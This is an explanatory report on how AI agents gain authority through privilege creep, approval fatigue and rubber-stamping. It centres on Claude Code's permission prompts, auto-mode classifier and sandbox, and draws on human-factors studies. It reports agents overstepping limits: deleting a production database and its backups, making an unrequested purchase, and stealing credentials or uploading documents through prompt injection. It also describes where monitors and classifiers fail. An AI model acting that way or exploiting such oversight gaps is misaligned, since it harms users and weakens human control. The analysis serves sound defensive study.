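# Privilege creep, approval fatigue and rubber-stamping as ways AI systems gain authority

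## What it means for an AI system to hold authority, and three ways it can grow

AI systems need permission to act on people's behalf, and people usually give it in small amounts, such as access to one mailbox, approval of one command, or a trial in one department. These permissions can add up over time. Privilege creep occurs when people grant permissions more often than they withdraw them, leaving a system with more than its current work needs. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as requests accumulate. It can end in rubber-stamping, where the reviewer approves actions without examining them and so no longer screens out bad ones.

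In an invented office of forty people, the manager connects an AI agent to the company calendar in January, with read-only access, so that it can find free slots for meetings. By March the staff are tired of copying its suggestions into emails, so the manager lets it send email. In June the bookkeeper goes on leave, and a colleague gives the agent access to the accounting software so that it can pay small invoices on time. The agent keeps that access when the bookkeeper returns in August. In October somebody lets it edit supplier records, because correcting them by hand took a whole afternoon. Each permission is sensible when it is granted, but nobody reviews the full list. By the following January, the agent can write to suppliers in the company's name, change the bank details on file for them and send money to those accounts.

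### Capability, permission and judgment

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running commands, sending messages or changing files. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the system plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. A person who gives an agent a task sets the goal and leaves most of the steps to the agent.

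A permission is a technical or organisational right to carry out a kind of action or reach a kind of data. Agents usually exercise technical permissions through credentials, secret keys or tokens that prove to another computer system who is asking. A credential can allow more than its purpose suggests. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, describes a coding agent that, during a routine task, used a token issued for managing internet domains. The token also allowed the deletion of live data, and the agent deleted a company's production database and every volume-level backup in roughly nine seconds.

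Access of this kind is often standing access, which lasts until someone removes it. The alternative is access that expires. Microsoft recommends giving an agent a minimal role by default, raising its permissions only while a particular task requires it, and lowering them automatically afterwards. Another safeguard is the permission prompt, a request for a person to approve or refuse one action before the agent takes it.

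An agent's model and tools determine what it can do, while its settings and credentials determine what it is permitted to do. A very capable system with no access to a bank account cannot pay anyone. Permission also differs from what the user wanted. Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby. The agent had the access it needed to buy a dozen for about $31 on his card, and did so, but he had asked only for information. Overreach is action like this that goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They conclude that permission systems should separate what an agent may technically do from what its user intended.

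An AI system can also hold authority when its judgment settles the outcome. If a loan officer signs whatever a scoring program recommends, the program's output decides who gets the money, even though the program has no right to grant a loan and a check of its permissions would find nothing unusual. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide, and real authority as "the effective control over decisions", whoever holds the right. The paper lists overload among the things that shift real authority towards a subordinate, and a loan officer could well be overloaded.

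### Three ways authority grows

The simplest way for an AI system's authority to grow is for people to grant permissions and not withdraw them. Microsoft describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick and the job only involves looking things up. Later the job expands to fixing the problems the agent finds, which requires permission to make changes, and the team grants broader access than it meant to. Nobody goes looking for surplus permissions because they cause no trouble in ordinary use, whereas a missing permission stops work the same day and somebody complains. Wang and colleagues classified 44 of their 695 incidents as cases of authority outgrowing its original purpose, and 28 of those involved highly autonomous agents. These counts cover only incidents that reached public databases, so they do not show how common the problem is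 in offices where nothing has visibly gone wrong.

Approvals can also stop filtering requests. If nearly every request a reviewer sees is harmless, "yes" is nearly always the right answer, and reading each request carefully starts to look like wasted effort. Reid and colleagues call the result oversight saturation. Reviewers come to over-trust the system's output, repeated requests wear down their attention until review becomes a reflex, and in time they may lose the skills they would need to judge the output. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, treats reviewer fatigue and rubber-stamping as a systemic risk where people spend their time authorising actions they did not initiate. The agent's permissions need not change during this process, but it gains real authority even though it must still formally ask for approval.

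Paying attention would not prevent every mistaken approval, either. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs to judge an action may lie outside that action. In the invented office, a change to a supplier's bank details looks routine, and so does a payment to that supplier an hour later. A careful bookkeeper could approve both without noticing that invoice fraud uses the same two steps.

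A third way an AI system can gain authority is through a trial that becomes permanent. A team running a six-week pilot has little reason to design careful roles for a system it may not keep, so it hands out administrator rights to get the system working. Microsoft warns that once the pilot works, teams never come back to tidy up the permissions, and that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. The person who approved the pilot decided only, roughly, that it was safe to try for a few weeks with people watching, but the system keeps running on that approval long after they have stopped watching.

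Meanwhile others build on the trial. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical procurement agent. To reduce friction, an organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time other agents come to rely on its output without checking it. An attacker who breaks into one minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Even without an attacker, removing the agent's access in the second year would disrupt far more than removing it in the first month.

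The same agencies still recommend gradual expansion. They advise starting with low-risk tasks, widening access in phases, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to extend an agent's autonomy and when to roll it back. When a pilot drifts into permanent use, access widens without that evaluation.

These processes also reinforce one another, most directly when a tired approver saves a permanent rule. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems and examines five commercial agents. Some of the proposals offer the "Always", "Once" or "Never" choices familiar from phones. Michael and Roesner note that users often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them. Someone who has pressed "Once" forty times in a morning has an obvious reason to press "Always". That creates an allow rule, a saved setting that lets the agent take that class of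 action without asking, even after the fatigue has passed. Some designs learn from past choices without anyone choosing "Always", which is risky because, as Salerno and colleagues point out, repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

Approval fatigue can also distort the decision whether to keep an agent after a pilot. Suppose a manager sees that staff approved 3,000 of the agent's actions and refused almost none. This record makes the agent look reliable even if staff stopped reading the requests by the second week, and the manager can't tell from the total whether they did.

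### Least privilege

Computer security has had a principle against surplus permissions for half a century. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Jerome Saltzer published five design principles in 1974, drawn from his work on Multics, an early computer system that many people shared. The following year he and Michael Schroeder expanded the article into a tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which gives eight principles. One is least privilege, the principle that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

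Their main reason for least privilege was that it limits the damage an accident or error can do. The case for it therefore doesn't depend on anyone being malicious, and it applies to a well-behaved AI agent as much as to a suspect one. Least privilege also makes misuse easier to investigate, since fewer programs could have caused it. Under a related principle, separation of privilege, a protection mechanism should where feasible need two keys that different people can hold, as a bank's safe-deposit box does, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat it. Before October the invented office had something like two keys, because one party paid suppliers and another controlled their bank details, but the last grant gave the agent both powers.

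Saltzer and Schroeder saw that the hard part of controlling authority is handling change over time. They were suspicious of systems that save effort by remembering the result of an earlier authority check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. They also noted that withdrawing authority is awkward, because cutting off a user in the middle of a job may cause severe disruption, while letting the user finish may be unacceptable. Their glossary includes an early form of the permission prompt called a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates an opportunity for human judgment about whether the access is needed.

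Least privilege is hard to apply to AI agents because it assumes that someone knows what the job requires, and an agent with an open-ended task works that out as it goes. *AI Security Priorities* observes that current access systems assume humans with stable roles and fairly predictable habits. One response is to give the agent very little access and make it ask for the rest, but the extra prompts add to the fatigue described above. A strict remedy for privilege creep can therefore make rubber-stamping worse. Saltzer and Schroeder offered least privilege as one of eight principles, which they meant as warnings rather than absolute rules. Another of the eight is that protection must be easy enough for people to apply routinely and correctly.

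### What "no single decision" means

Whether steps like these can give an AI system substantial authority without any single decision to hand it over depends on how we read "no single decision," which can mean two things.

On one reading, an AI system's authority can grow without anyone deciding to extend it, because a grant stays in place while the circumstances around it change. Wang and colleagues cite Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which kept returning saved content from more than 20,000 GitHub code repositories after their owners had made them private. The owners had granted no new access and had tried to withdraw existing access. A reviewer's fading attention also fits this reading, because the reviewer never chose to stop reading.

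On the other reading, the authority accumulated through many people's small decisions, and nobody approved the total. Microsoft gives the example of an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but the combination allows actions that no one explicitly authorised as a whole. Reid and colleagues use the term diffuse causation for harms that emerge from many individually reasonable actions, leaving investigators unable to find a decisive step. They were describing interactions between agents, but a year of reasonable permission grants has much the same structure.

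An expiry date works well against authority that grows without anyone deciding it should, because it forces somebody to choose. It does much less against authority that grows through a series of separate grants. Each renewal can be as sensible as the original grant, so the total can persist unless it is somebody's job to review it.

Whoever set up a system in which access never lapses did, in a sense, make a decision, and that matters for blame. But choosing a default for every account is different from concluding that this agent should control these payments. Cases clearly fall outside the question when a company or ministry considers the whole transfer and approves it, however unwisely.

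"Substantial" also needs a standard. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to class an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. A workable standard for authority as a whole covers scope (how many kinds of decision, over how many people), stakes (how badly a wrong decision harms the people it affects), and how hard the authority is to take back. Scope has to include decisions that the system's output settles in practice, or the loan program would count as having no authority. How hard authority is to take back depends on both whether someone can undo the action and whether the organisation can still withdraw the role. Revoking a credential may take a minute, but if the staff who used to do the work have left and other systems now depend on the agent, the organisation may be unable to do without it even briefly.

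A high score on one measure is not enough to make an AI system's authority substantial. A spam filter makes decisions about enormous numbers of messages, but most mistakes do little harm and the user can recover the message from the spam folder. The hypothetical office agent has real authority, but it is not yet substantial. Its scope is also narrow, and its mistakes can affect only one company's bank balance. The bookkeeper still remembers how to pay an invoice, so the office could take the whole job back in a week.

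## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, an AI company that has published unusually detailed figures on how people approve the agent's actions. The agent works on a developer's own computer, where it can edit files, reach the network and run shell commands, which are typed instructions that control the machine. Fixing one failing test may take dozens of actions. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company launched Claude Code with the simplest defence it could think of. The agent could read files freely, but a person had to approve its edits, shell commands and network access, and approval fatigue appeared within weeks.

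### Prompts, saved rules and bypass mode

In what Anthropic now calls Manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that could change something and shows the developer what it is about to do. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* documentation page reproduces a prompt for `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. The developer can answer "Yes", "No", or "Yes, and don't ask again", which also approves later commands that start the same way. The prompt may also offer a switch to auto mode, in which an AI model handles the approvals.

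When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a file edit, the approval lasts until the session ends. For a shell command, Claude Code saves an allow rule that applies to all future sessions in the same repository, the folder that holds a project's code and history. A user can therefore grant standing access with one keypress in the middle of another job. Claude Code limits this risk by offering the option only when the prompt can display everything the new rule would allow.

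Developers can also write allow rules by hand, and these are often much broader. A rule that allows any command starting with `python` lets an agent do nearly everything the developer's account can do, even though it looks like permission to use one programming language. The agent can write and run a Python script that deletes files, sends data over the network or starts other programs.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% with rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers equivalent in practice. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. If all these percentages refer to the same group of users, almost everyone who wrote a rule allowed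 nearly any shell command.

Bypass mode turns off the prompts and almost all other safety checks. The command-line option that starts it is called "dangerously-skip-permissions", and Anthropic's documentation recommends it only for isolated machines where the agent cannot harm the host system. On first use, Claude Code shows a warning and asks the developer to accept responsibility for whatever happens. It records the acceptance and skips the warning in later sessions.

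In June a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some of those developers may have isolated their machines properly, but Anthropic doesn't report how many did. It says 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, but that figure includes both people who turned off all prompts and people who were just tired of approving `npm test`. The allow rules are a clearer sign of privilege creep. Claude Code still formally required approval for shell commands, but perhaps half its active users had given most of that approval in advance.

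### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. It takes the later figure as a sign that many people click through reflexively, but accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users approve prompts without reading them. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse only that one, for an approval rate of 99.9%, which is higher than the rate among Claude Code's real users. Someone who approved everything unread would have a rate of 100%.

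The same point holds more generally. Let *d* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* the share of dangerous prompts that the reviewer refuses, and *f* the share of harmless prompts that the reviewer refuses. Then:

approval rate = 1 − *dc* − (1 − *d*)*f*

When *d* is 0.001, moving *c* from zero to one lowers the approval rate by 0.1 percentage points. Nearly all the variation comes from *f*, how often people refuse harmless requests, perhaps because they would have done the job another way. Users who approve 97% of prompts refuse about 30 in every 1,000, and they could refuse 30 harmless requests while approving the dangerous one.

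*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex in which a separate AI agent, which doesn't get tired, handles requests for approval. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within an area where Codex needs no approval. The reviewing agent examined the other 720 and approved 713, or 99%. In separate tests, it refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. A reviewer can evidently approve more often than Claude Code's users do and still refuse most of the actions it should.

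Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of those plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. So users are willing to tell the agent no. However, developers usually reject a plan because it takes the wrong approach rather than because it is dangerous, and a request to run the tests gives them much less to disagree with. The difference suggests that developers give plans more attention than individual requests, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they approve.

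The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. People may have been reading less, or newer models may have proposed fewer bad actions. Saved rules complicate this further because they stop routine commands from triggering prompts, which should leave a larger share of requests worth refusing.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Developers can supervise an agent by approving its actions or by watching it work and stopping it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of usage from late 2025 and early 2026, tracked both. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts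 working until it stops.

Anthropic concludes that people oversee the agent differently as they gain experience. Beginners check each action beforehand and so rarely need to step in, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when it goes wrong. If that is right, the agent's real authority has grown less than one would infer from the approval figures, because users still monitor its work.

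There are other explanations, several of which Anthropic mentions. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction anyway. Claude Code also started everyone in Manual mode at the time, so some of the growth in automatic approval may just come from people finding the setting they wanted. Anyone who reaches 750 sessions has presumably had good results with the tool, so they are a poor guide to how other people would behave.

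The most common reason people gave for interrupting Claude, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most of this is steering, so these figures are little evidence of whether the same people would notice a dangerous command. They would also have to notice it in time, and the coding agent described earlier took about nine seconds to delete a company's production database and its backups.

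Anthropic has since acknowledged that this style of supervision is fallible too. It depends on users who are technical and attentive enough to notice the agent drifting off course. Noticing this becomes harder as agents write more ambitious commands, and harder still when one person runs several agents.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic responded to users clicking through permission prompts by replacing the human approver. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) presents auto mode as a middle ground between reviewing every action and having no safeguards.

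Claude Code sorts actions into three tiers. In the first, it immediately allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, and any action that matches a narrow allow rule the user has saved. In the second, it allows edits to files inside the project folder, because developers can inspect and undo those with version control. In the third, an AI classifier allows or blocks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and tasks that the agent hands to other agents.

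Claude Code suspends broad allow rules while auto mode is on, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation, the rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode. A developer who returns to Manual mode to approve each step of a delicate job therefore also restores any `python` allow rule they added last spring.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, with instructions to err on the side of blocking, gives a one-word verdict. If it flags the action, the model considers the case again, this time reasoning it through, and that second verdict stands. The test results in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* show what each stage contributes:

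| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by staff) | Overreach missed (52 real cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The reasoning stage cuts false alarms from roughly 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions, but it also makes the classifier miss well over twice as much overreach. Anthropic could have kept the stricter filter, but a tool that blocks one harmless action in twelve would be tiresome to use, and some users would presumably have gone back to bypass mode.

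The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. It also withholds the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker could hide instructions in them. But without this information, if the agent proposes canceling a job called "abc123", the classifier can't check whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

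When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for permission. Auto mode resumes once the person approves the waiting action. In unattended runs, the March version ended the process when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, Claude instead skips the blocked action and keeps working.

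Auto mode automates permission decisions and also weakens a different check on Claude, by nudging it to keep going without stopping to ask clarifying questions. In the usage study, Claude asked for clarification on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it, and Anthropic described such pauses as an important kind of oversight.

### The planted-command experiment

Researchers can measure how often people refuse dangerous requests by planting one and recording the response. An approval rate doesn't measure this. Anthropic had a research vendor run such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the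 text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other two combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
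|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught nearly everything the testers caught. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. A person who reviews like these testers therefore adds almost nothing as a second check. The testers were also weakest where auto mode had failed, refusing about 5% of the 116 commands it allowed.

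The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, and studies of other kinds of monitoring give reasons to expect such fatigue. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the command's position at random. If the position wasn't random, the testers who got through 50 prompts before seeing the command may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

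Even near the start, before the testers had much time to tire, they let through about 83% of the dangerous commands. This early figure is a bigger problem for permission prompts than the later one, because fatigue can't explain most of those misses. Perhaps the testers didn't understand the commands, or assumed that a coding tool wouldn't propose anything harmful. Shorter sessions would not solve either problem.

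It is unclear how far this applies to working developers. The testers were looking at unfamiliar code and had no files of their own to lose. They were paid to complete a session, which gave them a reason to keep clicking. A developer working on her own company's database has much more reason to read the prompt. But people who know they are being watched often take more care than usual. Anthropic, which sells the product, commissioned the study and chose what to publish from it.

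The published results leave out false alarms, too. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't say how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands in this study. For auto mode, the 0.4% rate from March partly fills that gap. Even if the results are heavily discounted, the difference remains. If real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

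### What the classifier misses

Auto mode's 89% catch rate should also be discounted somewhat. In the March tests it missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, against 11% of the planted commands. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, so the two results don't conflict. The model behind the classifier also changed between March and the current version.

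The planted commands were clearly dangerous, while in the real cases the agent was trying to do what the user wanted and went too far. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

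In some of the 52 cases, an employee had refused the action, so a person had already caught what the classifier was supposed to catch. Anthropic therefore called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action, but a substantial improvement for anyone who would otherwise skip permissions.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, outside researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left the limits of the user's permission unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded those limits, partly because more than a third of all changes were file edits that never reached the classifier. The researchers attribute the difference between this and Anthropic's 17% to a different workload.

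A command can match the user's request and still do damage. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a deployment tool that also replaced a source file with a comment, and a database update that also dropped three tables. Auto mode allowed both because the user had asked for exactly those commands. A person shown the same prompts would probably have allowed them too. Under the paper's alternative, the approver gets a short report of what a command changes. For the update, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough evidence to block it.

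Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Unlike the paid testers, these users had something to lose. But they also chose their own mode. If developers keep manual approval for their riskiest projects, its harm rate would be higher even if they reviewed well.

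Other companies have reached similar designs. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has a reviewer that can open files before it decides, because a command such as `python script.py` doesn't show what the script does. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that the reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once. The reviewer is now the default for new Cursor users. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of staff had rules allowing every command starting with `python`, the same habit Anthropic found among its customers.

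OpenAI calls its version "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". That is accurate for formal permissions, because the agent gains no new access. But real authority shifts to an AI model, which now decides requests that a person used to decide. How much authority the person loses depends on how carefully they were reviewing requests, so the typical tester in Anthropic's experiment would lose very little.

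### Limiting what the agent can reach

Reviewers of either kind try to stop bad actions that the agent is able to take. A sandbox instead makes some actions impossible, by having the operating system restrict which files and network addresses the agent can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandbox must restrict both, because an agent with open network access could send out secret keys, and an agent with free access to files could escape the sandbox and reach the network.

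Claude Code's sandbox allows changes inside the project folder and blocks the network by default. The agent can do little harm within those limits, so it can mostly work without asking. Anthropic reports that this cut permission prompts by 84%. Sandboxing has an advantage over other remedies for approval fatigue because its limits hold even when nobody is paying attention.

They also work when the user has been fooled. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work. Its setup steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repeat attempts. A classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes has little basis for flagging this one, since the user supplied the instruction, but blocking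 the outside address would have prevented the theft.

The drawback is upkeep, because developers have to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the wider computer requires an exception. Exceptions can build up just as allow rules do, and even one may permit more than it appears to. For example, Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for general office work, had to be able to contact Anthropic's servers. Hidden instructions in an attacker's file made Claude upload a user's documents through that approved address to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving everything an agent can do there, and changed Cowork to reject requests that carry any key other than the user's.

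### From a drift to a default

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Enterprise customers and people who used Claude through cloud providers would still have to opt in for now. By late September auto mode was the default in the latest version, according to *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026). Anthropic's documentation now lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, except for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law. On 22 October Anthropic added that most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans would get the same default the following week.

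That last step goes beyond the evidence. Anthropic says the data in its August announcement are specific to Claude Code, whose users are mostly developers. When writing about Cowork, it had said that nobody should expect a non-technical office worker to judge shell commands. Approvals from such users were probably an even weaker check than the testers' approvals, but the figures on how well auto mode replaces approvals come from coding work.

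Until August, Claude Code's users had been giving up approval gradually, by saving rules and approving prompts without reading them, and no one had decided how much approval to give up overall. Anthropic then measured this behavior, concluded that a classifier would protect people better than manual approval, and switched to the classifier on a fixed date with published reasons. This was an explicit decision, but Anthropic made it on its users' behalf, and those who never opened the settings had no part in it. Vonk (2026) chose auto mode in June, but in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* considers the new default a different matter because it also covers everyone who never thought about it.

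In March, Anthropic aimed auto mode mainly at people who would otherwise skip permissions, but the August change does not mainly affect them. People who have set bypass mode as their default keep it unless they accept a one-time offer to switch. People who never changed their settings switch to auto mode automatically, including any who were reading every prompt. They see a notice, and they can return to Manual mode with a key combination or make it their default. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

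Anthropic bases its case for the change on the view that oversight changes as people and agents gain experience. In February it argued that people can oversee agents effectively without approving each action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. It warned against rules requiring approval of every action because they add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The planted-command experiment supports this warning. It gives less support to the idea that users who stop approving actions will supervise in another way, because it didn't test whether anyone notices a problem while the agent is running.

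In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval doesn't work and that auto mode is better, but he points to the 11% of dangerous commands that it still let through. His larger worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. He imagines a software package whose instructions include downloading some files before running the tests, with a tool that actually steals data. He can't see how any version of auto mode would stop this attack.

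He prefers agents that have no access to data or tools that could do harm. This is close to least privilege, and it faces the same practical objection. Anthropic argues that a coding agent is of limited use without access to a developer's files, shell and network, and that restricting agents sacrifices more as they become able to do more of the work. Within the company, Claude now routinely has enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access Anthropic says it would have refused outright a year earlier.

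## Experiments and surveys on people who supervise agents

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, most people approved a planted dangerous command even when it appeared early, before they had much time to tire. Researchers had seen similar lapses long before coding agents existed, among computer users clicking through dialogs, radiologists reading mammograms and students monitoring simulated aircraft. Their work suggests that tiredness is only one reason people stop checking, and perhaps not the main one.

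### Why people stop checking

Habituation means responding less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. People who see a dialog box often enough start to dismiss it as soon as they recognise it, before reading it. In a field experiment, researchers showed 12 variants of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a variant resembled a software licence agreement, the more people accepted it blindly, apparently out of a habit formed over years of accepting such agreements.

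People can also carry habits formed on harmless messages over to important ones. *The Fog of Warnings* describes an online experiment in which people got used to a frequent non-security notification and then saw a single security warning. Their mouse movements suggested that they paid less attention to the warning, and they were less likely to heed it. How strongly the habit carried over depended on how similar the two messages looked.

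The researchers attribute the result to this similarity and not to fatigue. This matters for the choice of remedy, because a reviewer who has learned that prompts are harmless will still believe it after a break that would relieve fatigue. A coding agent typically uses the same box and buttons to request approval for running tests and for deleting a database, so approving test runs trains reviewers to approve deletions too.

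Dangerous requests are also rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. In a simulated baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. The effect holds for experts too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session. The service's radiologists had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in their normal work than the six did in that session.

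*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* offers one explanation, which is that people searching for something rare give up sooner and inspect less of the image. The comparison with permission prompts is loose, because a prompt is a line of text and not an X-ray. But a reviewer who expects nothing wrong can easily stop reading at the first familiar word of a command.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored gauges and a map in a flight simulation. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

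Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 among students who watched the instruments without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so overconfidence in it doesn't explain these errors.

The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An aid can therefore improve average performance while making people much worse when it fails. An organisation that tracks only the average would see the improvement but not the errors the aid causes.

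### Asking people to set rules in advance

One remedy is to have the user decide once, at an earlier and calmer moment, what an agent may do, and have software apply that rule from then on. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry.

Each participant supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, involving email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. The user's tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach. The assistant proposed phoning the airport, buying $12 travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading the user's bank transactions and private messages, and announcing the trip publicly.

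Yan compared three designs. In the first, people approved or refused every action. In the second, an AI model had reviewed the actions beforehand, allowing eight and passing ten to the person. In the third, people set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five routine actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

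| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach prompts approved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Approve each action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The AI model in the automated-review group had passed all seven overreach actions to the person, so that group's result is weak evidence of how well a model blocks overreach by itself.

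The rules failed mainly because most of them deferred the decision until the assistant asked. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for everything. Under these rules, the assistant had to ask about 199 of 245 overreach actions, and people approved 133 of them. The assistant carried out 148 overreach actions in total, including 15 that ran under "allow" rules.

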